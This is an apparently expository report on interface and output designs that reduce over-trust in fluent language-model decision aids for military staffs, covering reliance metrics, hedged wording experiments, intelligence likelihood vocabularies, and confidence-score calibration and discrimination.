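# Interface and output designs against over-trust in fluent military decision aids

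## Fluent advice, over-trust and how reliance is measured

A decision aid is software that gives a person information, an assessment or a recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. Some newer aids run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, and their output is mostly prose. A military staff is the group of officers who gather information and prepare plans for a commander. An aid can summarise an order from higher headquarters for the staff. It can draft a staff estimate, which is a staff section's written assessment of a situation and how it affects the commander's options. It can also propose courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff develops and compares.

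One US channel for this work is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models. It opened with Google's Gemini for Government, according to Crispin Burke's *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), and later added a version of ChatGPT. The Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, says that version is for unclassified work, including planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* adds summaries of guidance documents and internal reports. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (September 2026) attributes that figure to a senior Pentagon official. The headquarters that run US operations around the globe also use the Maven Smart System. A 2026 report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a broader decision support system, a type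 that combines several AI tools to collect, share and act on data, so prose is only part of its output.

Three staff officers of the 101st Airborne Division, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, described their staff's use of models in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their lead planner talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed every word. Thirty minutes later the staff had a draft brigade order in the correct format. The staff also used models to extract tasks and deadlines from the division's order and to draft the mission analysis, but worked out courses of action by hand at the map. Some of the model output was polished but wrong. The officers list wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the map lines that coordinate movement), invented names for control measures that appeared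 nowhere in the original order, and movement times that were off by half an hour to an hour. Section chiefs caught these errors. The officers give no count and could not report errors that nobody caught, so we know from the article that such errors occur in staff work, but not how often.

### Why fluency is a poor cue

Fluency is how smooth, well organised and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true. Readers treat it as a sign of accuracy, with some justification when the writer is human. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the economics of signalling. Articulate prose used to take education and editorial labour, so a writer without competence could not easily fake it, and polish was a useful if imperfect signal.

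The 2025 paper *Plausibility as Failure* traces fluent but false output from language models to their training objective, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and which favours coherent language over factual accuracy. The fluency of a paragraph therefore does not depend on whether its facts are right, and a model can describe a fabricated phase line as smoothly as a real one.

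A study of scientific papers suggests that a feature of style can stop indicating quality once software can produce it easily. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a text detector to search 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, for signs of model assistance. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough proxy for quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of model assistance, but with a lower chance among model-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The data are observational and the detector is imperfect. The study also measured complexity, which differs from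 fluency because long words and sentences make a text harder to read, so it does not directly show that fluency has stopped indicating quality.

Zhang and colleagues tested readers more directly, asking 81 participants to judge fluent fabrications and true summaries. Without any added signal, participants rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true summaries 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not detect any ability to tell them apart. When a display showed how much of a text had verified support, the same readers rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher than the fabrications. But the experimenters had set that display to be correct every time. When Zhang and colleagues audited the real scoring software on 200 answers, it separated true from false barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 (a measure of how well a signal separates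 right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect).

Fluent text can mislead even experts at first. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, including writing legal judgments. The examining committee rated their style and language very highly, but the legal substance was poor, and even the jury initially thought the judgments seemed legally valid. These were specialists whose task was to examine the answers closely. A staff officer often has neither the time nor the grading criteria to do the same, and *Plausibility as Failure* notes that people under time pressure or mental load use tone, fluency and length to judge expertise.

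### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Over-trust means believing an aid to be more reliable than it is. This attitude may or may not show in behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce workload, so reliance does not depend on trust alone. An officer who over-trusts a model may still check every figure because the unit's procedure requires it. Another officer may have little trust in the model but paste in its paragraph because the briefing starts in ten minutes.

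Overreliance is accepting an aid's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Researchers can count these acts, but they cannot count an attitude such as trust. If users report on a questionnaire that they trust an aid less, that is weak evidence that they will accept fewer of its errors.

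Automation bias and algorithm aversion are well-documented and opposite tendencies. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, observes that people often trust generally reliable models even when they know the models sometimes fail. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide. It can arise after people see a system make mistakes, or when they overrate their own ability. Automation bias has received more attention for military users. CSET, in a report on decision support for commanders, warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and increase acceptance of erroneous recommendations. But a remedy for automation bias can easily produce algorithm aversion.

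### The advice experiment

Much of the evidence comes from the judge-advisor framework, an experimental design borrowed from studies of advice between people. A participant answers a question alone, sees the aid's advice, and then answers again. The experimenters know the correct answer and control how often the advice is wrong, so they can sort every final answer by whether the participant should have accepted the advice. Except in a few experiments, including some at West Point and in Israel, the participants have been civilians working on civilian tasks.

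Two rates describe the result:

Overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice received

Right-advice acceptance rate = right advice accepted ÷ right advice received

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a model's answer without explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. The underreliance rate is one minus the second figure, or 32.8%. Participants were also faster and more confident when the model was wrong. The experimenters had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, and they caution that the pattern probably reflects those questions. The 78.2% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of how often a staff would accept wrong answers about an order in its own field.

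Simple agreement has another weakness. Suppose that an officer receives 200 pieces of wrong advice. In 60 cases the officer had already made the same mistake and keeps it. In the other 140 the officer's first answer was right, and the officer drops it for the advice 40 times. The overreliance rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%. Yet the advice changed the officer's mind in only 40 cases. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) puts the principle, reliance cannot be inferred where first answer and advice agree. Finer measures therefore count only cases of conflict, where one of the two is right:

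| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

From these cases come two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits to Schemmer and colleagues:

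Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

RAIR and RSR both equal 1 for someone who always ends up following whichever was right, their own judgment or the advice. The officer in the example has an RSR of 100 out of 140, about 71%, which looks better than the 50% figure. One ratio can also change without the other. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports a study in which explanations affected how people handled good advice (RAIR) but had no significant effect on how they resisted bad advice (RSR).

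Alongside RAIR and RSR, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the aid's answer, whether or not the aid was right. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. If an officer expects a road move to take four hours, the aid gives six, and the officer settles on five, the weight of advice is 0.5.

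Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the measures, compares three views. When a person's initial answer, the advice and the final answer are all correct, the case counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view but is excluded under the view behind RAIR and RSR. Percentages from two studies may therefore have different denominators, so readers need to check which cases each study counted before comparing them.

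### Reliance in a chat window

A staff officer who works with a chatbot seldom receives a single answer to accept or refuse. Ibrahim and colleagues list the problems this creates for standard measures of reliance. The user asks, reads, asks again and edits, so there is no single moment of decision. A long answer may be right in part, and the user may keep one claim but drop the next. A draft estimate with forty statements could count as one piece of advice or as forty. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft and observing whether the user checks anything.

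Some staff products also have no known correct answer to check against. Pfaff argues that reliability is a workable standard when a system classifies objects or summarises information, because someone can in principle verify the output. A plan or a forecast of enemy intent can't be verified in the same way, because a failed plan may still have been the best available and a successful plan may rest on bad reasoning. The overreliance rate applies well to a wrong unit designation inside a course of action, but much less clearly to the choice between two courses of action.

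In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants a GPT-4 chatbot and inserted plausible false statements into its answers. The participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, under time limits that made the chatbot's help necessary. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers measured overreliance by the extent to which the planted errors appeared in the final work, then looked for patterns of activity that were associated with it.

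Participants with high overreliance tended to skip reading the task first, copy whole sections, return repeatedly to the chatbot's answers, and navigate to prominent parts of the page rather than specific passages. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot a follow-up question, and adopted the statement anyway. Participants with low overreliance read the task carefully first, moved through the text in smaller steps, and often edited what they pasted.

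The hesitation pattern deserves a staff's attention because asking the same model a follow-up question can feel like a check. Still, these are correlations among people recruited at two universities, with an average age of 22. Copying and pasting may be appropriate when a formatted order has to repeat a paragraph exactly. Of the three tasks, the article summary is closest to staff work, but no participant had a commander waiting or professional knowledge of the subject. The signs are better suited to prompting a second look than to judging an individual officer.

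### Less overreliance is not yet better decisions

Suppose a staff makes 1,000 two-way choices with an aid, and a new interface design cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30%. The design also cuts acceptance of right advice from 90% to 70%, because it makes the staff warier of all advice. Since each choice has only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly. The number of correct decisions is therefore the number of times the staff accepts right advice plus the number of times it rejects wrong advice.

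| Aid's accuracy | Interface | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | Old | 720 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 820 |
| 80% | New | 560 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 700 |
| 40% | Old | 360 of 400 | 300 of 600 | 660 |
| 40% | New | 280 of 400 | 420 of 600 | 700 |

Overreliance falls by the same amount in both cases, so the design would look successful in both if a study measured only that. But the design reduces the number of correct decisions by 120 with the better aid and increases it by 40 with the worse one. Because acceptance of right and wrong advice falls by the same amount here, the design breaks even when the aid is right half the time. More generally, if p is the aid's accuracy, the design helps only when (1 − p) times the fall in wrong-advice acceptance exceeds p times the fall in right-advice acceptance.

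It also helps to compare the staff's results with what the person or the aid would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes. Always accepting the advice of the aid, which is right 80% of the time, would give 800 correct decisions. The staff make 820 correct decisions with the old interface but only 700 with the new one, so with the new interface they would do better to accept all the advice.

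Counting decisions treats all mistakes as equal, which they seldom are in an operations order. With the 80% aid, the new design stops users from accepting wrong advice in 40 cases but leads them to reject right advice in 160 others. The design is worth using only if accepting wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. A false boundary between two units may well be that harmful, but an error in the wording of a routine summary could hardly be. This comparison also leaves out the time that extra checking takes.

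A more accurate aid makes general suspicion more expensive, but it does not make the remaining errors easier to catch. Pfaff relays an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. What a staff needs from a design is a wider gap between the two acceptance rates, and a design that merely lowers both has not supplied it. The candidates differ in what they change:

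- The words: hedges, which mark a statement as uncertain ("probably", "I'm not sure, but"); stated confidence, useful only so far as it matches actual accuracy; a terse, impersonal style; and standing warnings that the aid can be wrong.
- The layout: short, plain answers with the bottom line up front, the military convention of putting the conclusion or request in the first lines; visual confidence displays; templates that separate facts, assumptions and judgments; and disagreeing outputs side by side.
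- The order of events: cognitive forcing functions, steps that make the user think before accepting advice, for instance by recording an answer first; and aids that supply evidence but leave the answer unstated. These add friction, meaning any step, delay or effort before the user can see or accept advice.

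## Hedged phrasing in machine-written advice

A hedged line in a draft order might read "the lead battalion probably crosses the phase line at 0400". The designer hopes that the officer will stop at "probably" and look up the time in the order from division. This works only if the hedge marks a statement that is actually doubtful, the officer reads it as doubt about the answer, and the officer has some way to check. Without a way to check, a hedge can only make officers less willing to accept the statement, whether it is right or wrong.

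### What readers do with a hedge

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedged phrasing on 404 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real output of Microsoft's Copilot. Four answers were right and four were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges, another saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") on half of the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like") on half. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right. Participants could use any resource they wanted, including web searches and the links in the answers.

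| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person group agreed with the AI significantly less often than the group without hedges and gave significantly more correct answers. The impersonal group showed the same pattern, but its differences from the group without hedges were not statistically significant. The claim that first-person hedges work better is based on this contrast, which is fairly thin evidence because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy.

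Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group gives the opposite ranking. Impersonal hedges cut agreement significantly, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the drop with first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. This may be because first-person hedges made participants warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. Participants in the first-person group also reported less desire to use the system, at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges.

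Randomly placed hedges probably improved accuracy because participants could check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of unhedged ones. People who check an answer will usually keep it if it is right and have a chance to find the mistake if it is wrong.

Checking was far from complete, so the hedges also led people to accept less good advice. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right. Impersonal hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from 67.2% to 52.0%, but also cut acceptance of right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%. First-person hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from 56.4% to 48.0% and of right answers from 92.2% to 89.2%. By the break-even rule for two-way choices, impersonal hedges would increase correct decisions only if the aid were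 right less than about 57% of the time, and first-person hedges only if it were right less than about 74% of the time. These limits rest on rough estimates, but they suggest that random hedging would reduce correct decisions with an aid that is right 80% of the time.

Participants also spent about 23 seconds longer on questions with an impersonal hedge (2.23 minutes) than on those without (1.84 minutes). At that rate, forty hedged statements in a staff estimate would add about 15 minutes.

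Of the 186 participants who saw the hedges, 102 thought that the system could not answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. This is roughly how a designer would want hedges to be understood. A few thought that the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, which gave them less reason to check the answer. Some people behave the same with or without a hedge. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), another experiment with medical questions, many participants checked answers even without uncertainty information because they knew that AI makes mistakes, while others said that they simply trusted the AI.

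Unlike these participants, a staff officer knows the subject and usually has the source order to hand, which makes checking easier. But the officer may have far less time to check.

### How far each wording lowers reliance

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared about a hundred wordings. They showed 25 people in the United States trivia questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply but not the answer. Participants chose either to rely on the AI's answer or to look it up later.

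| Opening words | Share who would rely on the answer |
|---|---:|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It is possible it's" | 20% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The range from 4% to 96% is too wide to be due to chance, but it probably overstates the effect hedges would have in a command post, because participants had only the wording to judge by and could look up an answer without penalty.

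Readers relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" 86% of the time, almost as often as on openly confident ones (89%). They treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. If an aid hedges some of its statements, readers may therefore assume that the rest are sound.

### Why placement decides the result

If only wrong statements were hedged, readers could reject more bad advice without rejecting much good advice. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured how much of that benefit remains when a model's own uncertainty determines which statements are hedged.

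One experiment used a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces it needs. A language model picks those pieces from 24 similar ones that the person cannot see. The model may pick the wrong pink spiral and still report that it has placed the piece. In the United Kingdom, 210 people read recorded exchanges and decided how to respond to each placement, for example by accepting it or asking the model to verify it. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

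Participants who saw only the model's original messages accepted 78% of wrong placements and 79% of right ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Another group, which also saw a precise description of the piece the model had placed, accepted 57% of the wrong placements and still 79% of the right ones. The description improved their judgment without any hedge, because it gave them something to compare with their own picture of the target.

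Two further groups saw the descriptions with hedges added. For one group, the experimenters, who knew the correct pieces, put hedges on 36 wrong placements and no right ones. For the other, they used a method that a real product could use. They asked the model how probable each candidate piece was and added a hedge whenever the probabilities were widely spread. This produced 42 hedges, 29 on wrong placements and 13 on right ones. The table gives the share of placements that participants accepted, first with the description alone and then with hedges.

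| Placement | Experimenters placed the hedges | Model's uncertainty placed the hedges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong, with a hedge | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right, with a hedge | No such cases | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong, without a hedge | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right, without a hedge | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

When the experimenters chose which placements to hedge, acceptance of the hedged errors fell by 25 percentage points and acceptance of correct placements hardly changed. When the hedges were based on the model's uncertainty instead, the largest fall, from 87% to 49%, was for correct placements that were wrongly hedged. Poelitz and colleagues treat this fall as descriptive only, because it rests on 13 placements and they did not test it separately. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, which would fit the idea that readers take the absence of a hedge as reassurance,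 but this rise may also be noise.

Overall, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong placements was 37 points when the experimenters chose where to put the hedges and 10 points when the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, a significant difference. With descriptions and no hedges, the gap was about 21 points. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty therefore seem to have undone part of the descriptions' benefit, though the difference between 21 and 10 points was not statistically significant.

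Under the break-even rule, if refusing a right placement and accepting a wrong one count equally as mistakes, the experimenters' hedges would reduce mistakes overall for any aid that is right less than about 81% of the time, while the model-placed hedges would do so only below about 27%. In practice, refusing a right placement may just mean asking one extra question, so the 27% figure somewhat understates how useful the model-placed hedges are.

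The hedges were poorly targeted because the signal behind them was weak. About 69% of the model-placed hedges fell on errors, but 64% of all placements were wrong, so random hedging would have done almost as well. The researchers also tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the spread of their probabilities separated right from wrong placements with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66.

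Adding look-alike pieces to the board raised the models' error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed their stated uncertainty. A model tended to shift its confidence from the right piece to a similar wrong one. Staff documents contain many look-alikes, such as unit designations that differ by one digit. If models behave the same way there, they will fail to hedge the errors that a tired reader is likely to miss.

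### How models hedge when nobody asks them to

Few products have a separate mechanism for placing hedges, so readers usually see whatever the model writes by default. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each question once in full and once with its main reference removed, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

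The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge (60.8% to 82.5% across models), so an officer who checked only the hedged answers would have missed those errors. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. The wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, which is close to chance.

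The 75.3% figure depends partly on how Sadi and colleagues defined a hedge. They counted only wording such as "I think" or "might", and put "likely" and "generally" in the same class as plain statements. They also instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They tested no proprietary models, so the rates may not hold for the Gemini or ChatGPT versions on GenAI.mil.

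The incomplete questions resemble an ordinary staff problem, such as asking for "the battalion's start time" when the order covers three battalions. The models asked for clarification on about a third of these questions. When they answered instead, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, and only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information, so an officer would usually have had no warning that the model had picked a battalion.

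Zhou and colleagues trace the shortage of hedges to a stage of training in which people compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. They examined an open-source reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train such programs, raters were also somewhat less likely to prefer hedged text. The language models they examined used more hedges than confident phrases before this stage of training, and fewer afterwards. Those models date from 2023, but 2026 results from Sadi and colleagues suggest that the shortage has persisted in at least some newer ones.

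### Prompting and training models to hedge faithfully

The simplest remedy is to prompt models to say how certain they are. When Zhou and colleagues did this with nine models, the models expressed their degree of certainty much more often, but they favoured confident phrases, and 47% of the answers with those phrases were wrong. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but much of the confidence was misplaced.

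*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews later attempts to reduce overconfidence. Careful prompting and combining several answers can do so. Developers have also trained models directly to match their wording to their accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning can help in longer answers. But researchers still find a gap between how decisive a model sounds and how uncertain its internal probabilities are.

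Training a model to close that gap would make its hedges reflect its internal uncertainty, but this would help readers only to the extent that the model is more uncertain when it is wrong. In the puzzle experiment, the hedges followed the model's stated probabilities by design, yet they fell on wrong placements barely more often than chance.

Duan and colleagues propose correcting how a model's words are interpreted instead of changing the model. They used published studies of how people rate uncertainty terms to assign values to 115 of them, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". Then they prompted models to use such terms and checked whether the human values predicted which answers were right. The values did better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

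Their method, called VOCAL, replaces the human values with values learned from the model's record. Each term i gets a value cᵢ between 0 and 1, and an answer's score c is the average of the values of its terms. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the program chooses the values that minimise the average of

−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

VOCAL penalises a high score on a wrong answer and a low score on a right one. If a model uses "probably" alone in 100 answers and 62 are right, the value of "probably" settles at 0.62, whatever people normally mean by the word. A further adjustment pulls terms with similar meanings towards similar values, so that rare phrases don't get erratic ones. The researchers report that VOCAL separated right from wrong answers better than other methods that use a single answer, and about as well as methods that generate several.

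The learned values come from questions in mathematics, science and medicine with known answers. To use the method, a headquarters would need its own collection of model statements checked against real orders, and would have to repeat the work when the model changed.

### Fixed likelihood vocabularies

Intelligence staffs already use a controlled set of hedges. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analytic writing, ties each likelihood term to a range of probabilities. "Likely" and "probable" both mean 55 to 80%, and "very likely" and "highly probable" both mean 80 to 95%. The United Kingdom's Probability Yardstick works the same way, but there "likely" means about 55 to 75%.

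These terms describe the chance of an event, such as an enemy brigade crossing a river, while "I'm not sure, but" expresses doubt about the answer itself. To keep the two apart, the directive bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood term in one sentence. A language model doesn't keep this distinction unless someone trains or instructs it to, and "the enemy will likely cross on Tuesday" could reflect a reported forecast, the model's own guess, or just the usual style of intelligence writing.

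Ordinary readers do not interpret the terms as the directive defines them. In the trivia experiment, 68% of participants would rely on an answer that began "It is likely" but only 24% on one that began "It is probable", although the directive defines the two words as synonyms. For "It's very likely", the figure was 56%, lower than for "likely" alone. This evidence is limited because the participants were civilians without training in the terms, "It is probable it's" is awkward English, and the experiment measured willingness to rely on an answer rather than estimates of probability. Officers who know the table may read the words more consistently, but a commander's staff includes many people whose job is not writing intelligence assessments.

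Duan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who heard several probability terms in one statement tended to average them. A sentence such as "it is likely that the enemy may attempt a crossing" could therefore leave readers with a lower probability than "likely" is meant to convey.

An interface can print the range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", so that the reader knows which range the word stands for. Keeping the word also helps, since Kim and colleagues note that people often find verbal expressions more intuitive and that even experts frequently misread numerical ones. But the printed range does not show whether the model used the word correctly. Models attach different levels of uncertainty to these terms than people do. Duan and colleagues found, for example, that models often use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people associate with it.

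Including the directive's table in a prompt can make a model use the approved words, but does not by itself ensure that 55 to 80% of the events it calls "likely" will happen. Using the approved words with the wrong probabilities carries some risk, because a reader who knows the standard will assume that an analyst weighed the evidence and chose the term. Until a staff has compared the model's likelihood terms with actual outcomes, it would be safer to have the model copy such terms from human assessments, citing the source, and to leave new ones to the analyst.

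### Hedging everything

A developer who cannot place hedges well may put one on every answer. Readers then cannot use the hedge to tell right answers from wrong ones, and they may also learn to skip hedges, including any that mark a real problem.

The nearest evidence comes from a second part of the trivia experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds and told them after each one whether they had chosen well. When hedged answers were always wrong and confident ones always right, participants soon learned the pattern and chose well 97% of the time. In another version, five right answers in the first 20 rounds were hedged. Participants chose well in 66% of the misleading rounds and 98% of later ones. In a third version, five wrong answers were phrased confidently, and participants chose well in only 86% of the rounds that followed. They also relied on hedged answers more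 often than people had in the first part of the experiment (9% against 3%), even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

False confidence therefore did more lasting damage than misplaced hedges, and it weakened the hedges too. This is only partly reassuring about blanket hedging, because the players saw five misplaced hedges, not a hedge on every paragraph for months, and they learned the truth after every round. A staff may learn that a movement time was wrong only when the trucks arrive late, and may never learn that a hedged one was right.

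The medical experiment also had only eight questions, too few to show whether readers grow used to hedges. Participants who saw first-person hedges on half of the answers became less willing to use the system, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". If a military aid hedges every answer, some staff officers may ignore the hedges and others may abandon a useful aid.

A more specific hedge may avoid part of this problem. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring guide for medical answers from language models, gives a generic "please consult a doctor" two points out of five. An answer earns three if it names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, and the top score can require a suitable next step to reduce that doubt. The rubric reflects its developers' judgment of good answers and does not measure what readers do with them.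 The puzzle experiment also supports specific hedges, since a precise description cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged. In a draft order, "the movement time may be inaccurate" could apply to any movement, while "the order gives no rate of march, so this time assumes 30 kilometres per hour" gives the officer a figure to check.

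## Confidence scores and uncertainty displays when calibration is imperfect

A number seems less vague than "probably". A draft order could show a confidence score of 87% beside the time the lead battalion crosses the phase line, and an officer could decide to check any listed time with a score below 90%. Whether this rule catches the errors depends on how the software produces the score. It can compute one from token probabilities, ask the model for one, or compare repeated answers to the same question.

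### Where the scores come from

At each step in writing an answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* turned these probabilities into a score for each word:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average log probability is −0.51 and the uncertainty is 0.40. This uncertainty score measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the statement is true. A model may split its probability between "1st Brigade" and "First Brigade", which makes a correct designation look doubtful. It may also assign high probability to a wrong designation that fits the sentence.

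Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this distorts token probabilities further. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that once the reasoning contains a phrase such as "the answer should be C", the probability of C in the final line is biased. By then the model is largely repeating what it has already written.

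Asking a model to state its confidence requires no access to its internals. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that this is the only confidence measure available for many widely used models. But the stated number is also generated text, and it can be nearly useless. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, where chance is 0.5. A score based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, so the model's internals held information about correctness that its stated confidence left out.

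The third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the wording of each answer, and count how many answers agree. Ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one, and with free text the software must also judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Agreement is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. In another set of 2,000 trivia questions, Cacioli found that all ten answers were wrong on 36.5% of the questions. If those wrong answers match each other, the score will be high. The score would also be high if an order from division contained a typing error in a start time, because every sample would repeat the error.

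Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for repeated samples, but that figure appears to be based on how many of the ten answers were correct, which can't be counted without the answer key. A staff could only count how many answers agreed with each other, so it should not expect an AUROC close to 0.999.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration means that the score matches actual accuracy, and discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort N answers into groups with similar scores, often ten groups of equal width. For each group m, which contains nₘ answers, they compare average confidence with the share of right answers:

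ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

An ECE of 0 means that confidence matches accuracy in every group, and an ECE of 0.20 means that they differ by 20 percentage points on average.

Suppose that two aids each answer 100 questions and each get 70 right:

| Aid | Score shown | Answers with this score | Right | Wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
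| B | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Aid A shows 90% confidence on every answer but is right 70% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. Aid B has an ECE of 0. If each aid gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, an officer with time to check 50 would find 25 of the errors by checking the answers that Aid B marks 50%. With Aid A, the officer would have to pick 50 answers at random and would find about 15 errors.

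A developer could rescale Aid A to show 70% on every answer. Its ECE would then be 0 as well, but the officer would still find only about 15 errors, because all the answers would still have the same score. The two aids differ in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Aid A scores 0.5 before and after rescaling. Aid B has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answer scores higher in 1,125 and ties in 850, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) ÷ 2,100, or 0.74.

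Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If Aid B showed 99% and 90% instead of 90% and 50%, its ECE would rise to about 0.25 but its AUROC would stay at 0.74. Relabelling the two scores would correct the calibration.

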